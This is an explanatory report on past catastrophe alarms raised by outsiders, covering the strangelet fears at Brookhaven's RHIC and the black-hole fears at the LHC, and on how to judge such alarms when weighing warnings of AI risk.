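# Outsider catastrophe alarms that proved unfounded or overblown, and what they imply about AI risk

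## What counts as an outsider alarm, and how one is judged afterwards

An outsider alarm is a public warning of catastrophe whose main promoters do not work in the field that studies the feared mechanism. Such warnings have concerned particle colliders, food supplies and earthquakes, and specialists have often replied that the danger was slight or imaginary. People who now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity are told that earlier prophets of doom were wrong too. How much should past false alarms count against outsiders who warn of catastrophe when specialists disagree?

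The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay adapted from the book *Enlightenment Now*, gives past false alarms much weight. Pinker likens the fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, the date fault that many people expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000. Pinker also argues that false alarms do harm, since fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. Both of those alarms came largely from governments and their advisers, so they are better evidence of the harm a false alarm can do than of whom to distrust. AI as Normal Technology's sceptical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may arrive too late to be of use, but says that governments cannot act on every speculation.

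### Who is an outsider

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) defines a field in *Epistemic Trespassing* as a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, and an expert as someone with enough relevant evidence to answer those questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret it well. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Distinction in one field doesn't make someone an expert in another. Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, was an outsider when he recommended huge doses of vitamin C against cancer.

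In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) picture expertise on a disputed scientific question as a target. The bull's-eye is the "core-set", often only a dozen or so scientists who work directly on the question. Other scientists form the ring around it, and the public forms the outer ring. Collins and Evans argue that the two rings should count as one, because scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism. They do count people without certificates as experts if they have learned a specialist skill from experience. They also observe that people just outside the core, who hear of a dispute only in condensed form, tend to become certain sooner. An outside scientist may therefore be too sure that a danger is real, or that somebody has already ruled it out.

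Distance from the core is a matter of degree. Cases in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* run from the inside outwards:

- Physicists of the Manhattan Project, who checked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, were insiders.
- So were the biologists who in 1974 asked for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms).
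- David Brin, a science fiction author active in the community that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, stood partly inside it when opposing the sending of messages to space.
- Stephen Hawking, a physicist, warned against the same messages from further out.
- Members of the public who feared the Brookhaven collider in 1999, after reading press reports, were outsiders on any definition.

Some questions have no single core group of experts. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields, and gives the example of the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A review of a later book by Collins and Evans, in American Scientist, objected that their scheme suits problems where one specialty is plainly the relevant one, and works less well where several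 compete. This objection hardly applies to alarms about colliders, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of famine, where ecologists, agronomists and economists could each call the others outsiders. It also matters a great deal for AI, where some of the people giving the warning work or have worked at the companies that build the systems.

Ballantyne holds that experts who know they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a defence, such as grounds to think that the other field has nothing relevant, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. Ballantyne expects the last defence to be among the most common, but notes that a transferred skill does not supply the missing evidence. Levy and Varley reply in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have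 recognized, provided they also know how and to whom to defer.

An outsider's warning may still be true. Philosophers call trespassing higher-order evidence because it bears on how someone reached a belief, and only indirectly on whether the belief is true. Ballantyne also allows that people may properly investigate questions on which they should hold no confident opinion. An outsider who asks specialists to check a danger is therefore much better justified than one who announces that the danger is certain.

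### Four verdicts

Afterwards, an alarm can receive one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded | The feared mechanism does not exist or could not have operated | Positive evidence against the mechanism, from experiment, well-tested theory or a natural test |
| Overblown | The problem was real, but the likely harm was much smaller than claimed | A record of the original claim, and an estimate of the harm to expect without special measures |
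| Averted | The harm would have come but for the action the alarm prompted | A mechanism known to work, action that reached it in time, and some comparison with what happens when nobody acts |
| Unresolved | The evidence supports none of the other verdicts | None: this is the default |

A natural test is a case where the feared conditions have already occurred, either in nature or in a group left untreated. It can support any of the first three verdicts, depending on the outcome.

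A lack of visible harm is not enough to show that an alarm was unfounded. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which a government had regulated a risk that did not exist. They required at least "high confidence", meaning 67 to 95%, in the scientific evidence of no harm. Of 88 cases that other writers had proposed, only four passed. About a third turned out to be real risks. In roughly another third, the question was still open, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Mobile phones were one example at the time. Most reviews had found them probably harmless over less than ten years of use, but there was too little information about longer use.

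Those numbers depend on the criteria. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original version of the count labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". The objection is partly fair, because people who defend precaution and people who dislike regulation will be tempted to classify doubtful cases in opposite ways. Treating "unresolved" as the default limits this bias but leaves more cases open.

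Acid rain shows that the verdict on an alarm can depend heavily on how the original claim was worded. Critics of regulation listed it as a false alarm. A 1996 United States government assessment found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, and said the damage might spread if pollution did not fall. Hansen and Tickner therefore count acid rain as a real risk. The same findings would support calling a prediction of dying forests across the continent "overblown", but not a warning that unchecked pollution would damage vulnerable forests.

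Hansen and Tickner also excluded alarms on which no government acted, since their subject was regulation. These cases are among the most useful for judging alarms, because government action can't be the reason the harm didn't occur. For example, health agencies kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, and large studies then found no link.

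### When nothing happens

An alarm is harder to judge when people acted on it, because successful prevention removes the evidence that prevention was needed. This is known as the preparedness paradox. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), writes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets. He gives the example of scientists who warned in the 1980s that depletion of the ozone layer would cause skin cancers. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. A critic of one of Tabarrok's papers later cited those warnings as exaggerated because the disaster had not happened. The paper, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), blames the poor response to COVID-19 on short-sighted voters and officials' fear of blame. Successful prevention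 does little to change those incentives when people can't see what it prevented.

People whose alarms proved wrong can use the paradox as an excuse. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 to a salesman of elephant repellent who points to the absence of elephants. His evidence is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. Whether or not he is right about Y2K, a claim that disaster was averted should be supported by this kind of comparison with a group that did not act, or by an independent account of what the hazard would have done.

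When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, and prevention isn't the reason, the warning may still have been reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain was similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as experts then knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. The programme reached about 40 million people and led to some deaths, but the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner count this among their four genuine false positives, though the alarm came from insiders. The officials who gave the warning nevertheless had good grounds for it in March 1976. One can still think the response was hasty, since one member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and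 storing it until a clearer signal appeared.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, yet they rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of these experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

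The everyday meaning of "false alarm" also causes confusion, because it ignores how likely the forecaster said the event was. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur when a warning is issued. By that definition, a forecaster who correctly gives a disaster a 5% chance raises a false alarm 19 times in 20. Kat Woods (2022) made the same point in a fable, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, in which villagers stop listening after two warnings pass without harm and a wolf eats them on the third day.

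The fable has limits. One reader commented that a boy who shouts whenever the chance of a wolf passes 5% resembles an oversensitive car alarm, which people sensibly learn to ignore. A long enough run of warnings with no wolf also counts against the boy's figures: if each of 60 independent warnings really carried a 5% chance of a wolf, the chance of no wolf ever appearing would be only about one in twenty. And the defence works only for people who gave low odds to begin with, not for someone who said disaster was certain by a given date.

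### Base rate, reference class and likelihood ratio

One idea from probability that helps in judging a record of failed alarms is the base rate, the share of cases in a defined class that turn out a given way. Here it is the share of alarms that prove true, which can be low even when the people raising them are fairly good at spotting danger. The same problem arises in medical testing. Maguire and Looi explain in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* that when a disease is rare, a patient who tests positive on a good test is less likely to be ill than one would expect. Healthy people so outnumber the sick that even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. Catastrophes are also rare, so most alarms should prove false, and someone who knows nothing else about a new alarm has reason to doubt it.

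To find a base rate, one has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases with which to group the new one. Any event belongs to many such classes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that an event's probability can change with how it is classified, and argues that this problem affects nearly every interpretation of probability. For example, a warning that a collider will destroy the Earth belongs with predictions of the end of the world, but also with warnings about the side effects of new technology. The share of end-of-the-world predictions that have come true is zero, but nobody would be left to record one that did. The share is higher for warnings about new technology, which include the correct warning about ozone. Freitas Groff (2023) tried several ways of interpreting and combining reference classes for human extinction by 2070 caused by artificial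 general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The resulting starting probabilities ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone from that starting point. It is the probability of the evidence if the alarm is true, divided by its probability if the alarm is false. An outsider's sincerity has a ratio close to one, because sincere people raise both true and false alarms. Specialists' dismissal of a warning also has a ratio close to one if they would have dismissed it without looking, whether or not it was sound. But if a careful study of the mechanism finds no danger, that should lower one's estimate a good deal, because such a finding is much more probable if the alarm is false. Past false alarms affect the estimate through the base rate, and they matter most when there is little evidence about the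 mechanism itself.

### The six episodes

This report examines six cases: strangelets (hypothetical lumps of quark matter) at the Brookhaven collider, black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the Y2K bug, the mass famines forecast around 1970, the fears of runaway matter raised by polywater and self-copying nanomachines, and Iben Browning's earthquake prediction for December 1990. They differ in who raised the alarm, whether anyone acted on it and how the question was settled. Computer scientists themselves warned about Y2K, but Browning was not a seismologist. Governments and firms spent heavily on fixing software, while physicists went ahead and ran the colliders. Laboratory work settled the question of polywater, and the earthquake prediction could be checked by waiting for the date.

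All six cases were chosen because the predicted catastrophe did not happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often outsider alarms are wrong. That estimate requires a list that also includes alarms that proved right. One such list is the 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s that Allan Mazur judged with 30 to 50 years of hindsight in *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

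## Strangelets at the Brookhaven collider, 1999 to 2000

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, was preparing to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring and smashes them together at 99.995% of the speed of light. Physicists hoped to melt the nuclei into a plasma of quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and so recreate the first microsecond after the Big Bang. Some members of the public feared that the experiment would destroy the Earth.

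### From black holes to strangelets

The alarm started with readers of Scientific American, who sent the magazine a flood of worried letters after it described RHIC in March 1999. In July it printed one from Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collisions could create a miniature black hole that would sink to the Earth's centre and devour the planet within minutes. His own calculations indicated that RHIC's energy was too low, but he said they might be wrong and asked whether the machine was certainly below the threshold. This was a reasonable question for an outsider. He had been less tentative in May, when he asked a federal court in San Francisco to stop the machine, as the legal scholar Johnson (2016) recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

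The editors asked the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, to reply. According to Discover's *World Science Festival*, Wilczek remembered the letter-writer, Wagner, as a banana farmer in Hawaii. Wilczek dismissed the black holes because RHIC's energies were far too low to produce strong gravity. He then raised a danger that Wagner had not mentioned. He wrote that there was "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions would make strangelets, and that one might worry that a strangelet would grow by converting the matter around it. He compared this to "ice-9", a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. Wilczek thought such a disaster implausible because strangelets, if they existed at all, would not be "aggressive" and would start out very small.

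The fear that made RHIC famous came from a specialist who was trying to reassure people. The Sunday Times of London took up the story on 18 July under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to Physics World's *newspaper heightens collider fears*, the Sunday Times reported that Brookhaven had set up a committee to investigate whether the project could go "disastrously wrong". Five days later, a teacher told a physics mailing list that a student had asked about an experiment supposedly cancelled that day because it might produce a tiny black hole or strange matter. In *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), another member replied by copying out the letters from Scientific American.

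Accelerator physicists had been discussing similar fears among themselves for 25 years. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes how these fears arose at the Bevalac, an accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. In 1974 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclear matter might have an unusually dense and stable form. At a conference that year someone asked what would happen if such matter could grow. A committee that included Lee met in January 1978, after the Bevalac had begun colliding light nuclei but before it could accelerate the heaviest ones. After a day and a half it agreed unanimously that there was no danger. To grow, the new matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and have no electric charge, since a positive charge would repel other nuclei. Cosmic rays had also bombarded the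 Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without harming it.

Both arguments came up again in 1999. Few people at Brookhaven could have learned them from the Berkeley committee's one-page paper, which never circulated widely. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the office couldn't find one.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to examine the new fears: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. Jaffe told a student newspaper that the safety question was "absurd", and that Marburger had been in a difficult position because he would seem careless if he ignored it, but people would take a committee as a sign that the danger was real.

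### What a disaster would have required

Each proton or neutron in ordinary matter contains three quarks, all of them up or down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and soon decay into these lighter kinds. But no two quarks of the same kind can occupy the same state, so quarks that are squeezed together must take states of higher and higher energy. If some of them turn into strange quarks, they can occupy low-energy states, which may save more energy than their extra mass adds. Physicists call the resulting mixture strange matter, and it may exist under the enormous pressure in the cores of neutron stars. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be stable even without pressure, and that a small lump of it, called a strangelet, could have less energy than an ordinary nucleus with the same number of quarks. Nuclei would still not turn into strangelets spontaneously, because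 many of their quarks would have to change at the same moment.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, physicists at the European laboratory CERN, worked out how a disaster would unfold. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. The larger strangelet might be positive, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would be heavy enough to fall through rock to the centre of the Earth. At 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom, and its charge would no longer matter. Eventually the planet might become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

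The Brookhaven committee took this possibility seriously. In the revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, wrote that they knew of no absolute barrier to the growth of such an object, if it existed and a collision produced it. But they argued that four conditions would all have to hold, and that each was unlikely:

- Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. The forces that gluons carry between quarks are repulsive on average, so they tend to push strange matter apart. Rough calculations made stability "unlikely, but not impossible", and astronomers had found no sign of stable strange matter anywhere.
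- Very small strangelets would have to last long enough to come to rest in surrounding matter, about a ten-millionth of a second. Small lumps have a lot of surface for their size, and surfaces cost energy. The same effect makes light nuclei less stable than iron. Strangelets lighter than about 10 to 30 protons would probably fall apart.
- Heavy-ion collisions would have to be able to produce them. Strangelets are cold, loosely bound objects, and the collisions are extremely hot. Physicists have compared the task to producing an ice cube in a furnace.
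- The stable form would have to be negatively charged. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge. Strange quarks are heavier, so strange matter should contain fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Stronger forces between quarks could reverse the charge, but they would also tend to break the matter apart. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in a solid, like an unusual atom.

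Jaffe and colleagues put a number on the third condition. At the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older and less powerful Brookhaven accelerator, clumps of protons and neutrons became about 50 times rarer with each particle added. Each strange quark was thought to make them roughly another five times rarer. A typical dangerous strangelet would be as heavy as 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two, so one can start there and add 18 more particles:

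0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC was due to make about 2×10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, which gives a chance of about 2×10⁻³⁵ that it would produce such a strangelet. The estimate assumes that the clump would always rearrange itself into strange matter, which tends to overstate the risk. But it also extrapolates a pattern found in small clumps far beyond anything an experiment could check.

The same model implied that RHIC was safer than earlier machines. Hotter collisions are less likely to form clumps, so strangelets should have been easier to make at the AGS or CERN. Experiments at both laboratories had looked for them in as many as a billion collisions and found none. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that these searches were too small to prove RHIC safe, since it would produce hundreds of times more collisions.

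### Cosmic rays as a natural test

Both groups also looked for evidence that depended less on the theory of quarks. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei moving at nearly the speed of light, and these nuclei have been colliding with one another and with planets for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could cause a catastrophe, some of these cosmic-ray collisions should have done so already.

The argument is simplest for another fear that the committee examined, vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, a little as water can be liquid or solid. If our vacuum is not in its most stable state, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable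 heavy-ion collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe from which such a change could have reached us. If none of them triggered it, the chance per collision can hardly be more than 1 in 10⁴⁷. For all of RHIC's planned collisions together, the limit is therefore:

2×10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2×10⁻³⁶

This treats iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, as equivalent to gold. If only nuclei about as heavy as gold count, the limit weakens to 2×10⁻²⁶.

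To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues cited the fact that the Moon has not turned into strange matter despite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays hit iron nuclei on its surface about 6×10¹⁰ times a second at AGS energies or above, or some 10²⁸ times in five billion years.

Collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC in the speed of what they produce. At RHIC two beams meet head-on at equal speed, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon a moving nucleus hits a stationary one, so most of what comes out keeps moving at high speed. A fast strangelet would hit other nuclei in the soil and probably break into harmless pieces. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive, and allowed for a millionfold loss compared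 with RHIC.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Equivalent number after break-up | Upper limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2×10²² | 2×10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2×10¹⁷ | 2×10¹¹ | 1 |

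The last row is closest to what RHIC would do, but it sets no limit. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on the first row, because they thought that lower energies favoured strangelets and that iron was nearly as good as gold for making them. Both assumptions are plausible, but they come from theory. A gold nucleus is more than three times as heavy as an iron one, and gold-gold collisions on the Moon are too rare to provide a test.

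Wagner also rejected the cosmic-ray argument, for different reasons. In *Rebuttal to Letter in Scientific American* (1999), he wrote that reports of cosmic rays with enough energy were extremely rare and uncertain, and that such rays never strike near liquid helium, which he believed a strangelet would probably need to start growing. He was partly right about the measurements. Physicists had recorded cosmic rays with far more energy than RHIC's collisions, but both groups had to extrapolate to estimate how many were heavy nuclei at the relevant energies. Helium has no special role in the growth process that either group described.

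Dar and colleagues tried to close the gap in the Moon argument by assuming the worst. In their scenario, only nuclei as heavy as gold or lead could make strangelets, only at RHIC's energy or above, and the strangelets always emerged at rest relative to the collision. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, as nuclei do at RHIC. These collisions are very rare, but before a star like the Sun forms, its gas fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, and strangelets could have been accumulating in it for ten billion years. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet, each star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them on average.

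A strangelet would consume its star and release about a hundred times as much energy as the visible explosion of a supernova. A typical galaxy has around 2.5×10¹⁰ stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding another 50%, or 0.0025 explosions a year:

(2.5×10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × *p*) ÷ 10¹⁰ years < 0.0025 per year

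This makes *p* less than 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's planned lifetime, the chance of disaster would be below 2×10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They also considered the case in which strangelets consumed stars too slowly to make them explode. Those stars would shine unusually brightly, and the limit on *p* was the same.

### Gaps in the evidence, and the word "comfortable"

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000). He pointed out that the Moon argument fails if gold makes dangerous strangelets much more readily than iron does, whatever their speed. The supernova argument could also fail if strangelets lived for longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. One made at RHIC could then still start to grow, while almost all those made in space would decay before they became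 part of a star. The argument could also fail if strangelets in space turned into something harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, the main gas they would meet there.

Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point about lifetimes and thanked both Kent and Wagner for corresponding with them about it, so Wagner had helped to improve the safety analysis. He had also proposed that even a positively charged strangelet could grow by fusing with light elements. The committee calculated the rate for a strangelet with six units of charge in hydrogen at room temperature and got about 10 to the power of minus 200,000 per second, which is effectively zero.

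None of these gaps makes a disaster likely, because each requires another unlikely assumption in addition to the four that a disaster already needed. But the limit of 1 in 50 million holds only if the assumptions behind it are correct, and neither group had shown that the chance of a mistake in them was anywhere near that small. Toby Ord and colleagues later developed this point into a general account of how safety arguments fail.

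Kent also objected to how the physicists described their results. In its first version, the committee included limits equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth, and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public in this way. His published paper gave the figure as 1 in 5,000. He corrected this in 2015 after Johnson questioned it, but the 1 in 5,000 figure is still often repeated.

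Kent also guessed at how the mistake arose. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Its survival therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. So its survival rules out a probable disaster, but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be intolerable.

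Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They had shown that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million per year. Over 500 million years, that limit allows for a high chance of destroying the Earth.

To judge whether such limits were good enough, Kent multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called this calculation "absurd". Kent replied that it was elementary risk analysis. He also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. The same standard applied to the world's population would require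 a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and much lower if future generations counted.

Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. His argument shows that the astronomical evidence alone could not meet a strict standard of safety, not that RHIC was dangerous. One could object that he weighed the risk but not the benefits, since basic research might one day save lives. Kent thought this partly fair, but replied that it could at most justify taking the risk, not calling it negligible.

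In its revised report, the committee tightened the weakest of the limits Kent had criticized from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, dropped the word "comfortable", and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also changed the main basis of its case. The original report, as quoted in Physics Today, had concluded that "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both" excluded every disaster. In the revision, Jaffe and colleagues based their confidence on physical theory and said they did not consider the cosmic-ray limits central. They argued that anyone could evade those limits by inventing special properties for strangelets, but that this would not make strangelets any easier to produce.

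That is a good reply on the physics. Several independent theoretical arguments would have to fail together for the collider to be dangerous, and Kent agreed that physicists generally found them convincing. The reply was less satisfactory as an account of how the public had been reassured. Kent understood that the government had relied partly on the first version when it approved the experiments, and in April 2003 Brookhaven was still directing readers to that version on its website.

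Other critics questioned whether the right people had assessed the risk. Richard Posner, a federal judge, noted that all four members of the committee either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted its results for their own work. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who thought the danger "tiny", proposed that one team should assess the risk while another tried to prove the experiments dangerous. Kapusta defends the committee, arguing that its members had mostly not worked together and that physicists enjoy finding fault with one another's calculations. This is partly true, since Dar's group found the flaw in the Moon argument, but Kent, who had no part in the project, was the one who got the word "comfortable" removed.

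### When survival proves little

A subtler problem with the cosmic-ray argument is that it relies on our own survival. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Suppose that vacuum decay typically wiped out a region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be gone, but anyone who remained would look back on an unbroken history, just as we do. The 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions in our past therefore can't establish that vacuum decay is rare or support the limit of 2×10⁻³⁶.

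The remedy is to use evidence that could have turned out differently with us still alive to see it. A planet that became a black hole or a lump of strange matter would still exert gravity on its neighbours, yet every planet from Mercury to Neptune is intact. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of distant stars, and have found many stars more than ten billion years old. The supernova argument also uses this kind of evidence, because a distant star could explode without harming anyone here. The Moon's survival is more doubtful evidence, since a violent conversion so close to the Earth might have killed any observers.

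Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because its effects arrive at the speed of light, without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. Vacuum decay would destroy regions where planets had yet to form as well as those that already had them. If it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. From estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that a catastrophe of this kind strikes a given place less than about once in a billion years. They then took from the Brookhaven report that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. The yearly risk from accelerators would then be below:

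10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹²

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected to the first published version of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. If catastrophes destroy only existing planets, at a steady rate, then early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's age can't be used to infer how common catastrophes are. This is right for strangelets, but vacuum decay would also stop planets from forming. In their longer version, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's age only for vacuum decay and rely on planets and old stars for the other risks, which largely answers Kent's objection.

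Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the factor of 1,000 depends on the committee's more favourable assumptions. Under its most cautious ones, he put the factor at only ten. Nobody had shown that the chance of the cautious assumptions being right was as small as 10⁻¹². The figure is best read as conditional on natural and artificial collisions being alike.

### RHIC since 2000

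RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and was still running in the 2020s, though it was meant to operate for ten years. Johnson reports that by 2015 it had also collided copper and uranium and could produce many times more collisions than its designers had planned. Physicists at STAR, one of its detectors, searched 61 million head-on gold collisions for strangelets and reported in 2007 that they had found none. A search of that size can't rule out strangelets that appear much less often than once in ten million collisions.

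When Johnson and a colleague asked about the upgrades in 2014, Brookhaven replied that years of collisions had caused "no issue". Johnson objects that a strangelet might grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time, and Dar and colleagues did consider growth lasting centuries or longer. The years without incident are therefore much stronger evidence against a rapid disaster than against a slow one. A slow disaster would still require a small, long-lived, negatively charged strangelet, which theorists have strong reasons to think RHIC could not make. The strangelet would also need some special property to explain why stars show no sign of the same process. On this evidence the alarm was unfounded, although strange matter may exist.

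## Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, 2008

In 1999 physicists answered the fear of black holes at Brookhaven by saying that no collider of the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. By 2001 some theorists thought that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva, might produce black holes, and they hoped that it would. The LHC was designed to send protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel and smash them together at up to 14 trillion electronvolts (14 TeV), seven times the energy of its nearest rival.

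### How black holes became possible

Under Einstein's general theory of relativity, the LHC has no chance of making a black hole, because gravity between particles is far too weak. Each collision releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, according to Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), who wrote CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. But some theories give space extra dimensions that are too small to notice. In these theories, gravity at very short distances is much stronger than its everyday weakness suggests. The force between two masses a distance *r* apart follows the rule

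force ∝ 1 / *r*^(*D*−2)

where *D* is the total number of dimensions, including time. In the familiar world *D* is 4, and halving the distance makes gravity four times stronger. If *D* is 6, halving the distance makes it 16 times stronger. Beyond a certain distance, called the crossover scale, gravity follows the familiar rule again.

In 2001 Steven Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a colleague estimated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if theories of this kind were right. Another team made similar predictions around the same time. Johnson (2009) recounts this in *The Black Hole Case* and adds that CERN then needed a new safety argument.

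Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that small ones do so faster than large ones. A 2003 CERN study accepted that the LHC would produce black holes if the new theories were right, but concluded that they would evaporate in this way too fast to do any harm.

Nobody has observed Hawking radiation, and a few specialists had doubts about the theory. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer wrote that it rested on "dubious assumptions". In 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later told the New York Times that critics of the LHC had missed his point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

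By 2008, an outsider could cite specialists who had suggested that the LHC might make black holes, and others who had suggested that black holes might last. This made the fear much less absurd than it had been in 1999. But none of these specialists had said that the LHC was dangerous, and a disaster would require both ideas to be true.

### Wagner, Sancho and Rössler

Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the alarm about Brookhaven, used Unruh's paper to argue that CERN could no longer rely on black holes evaporating. Early in 2008 he and Luis Sancho, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory", asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC.

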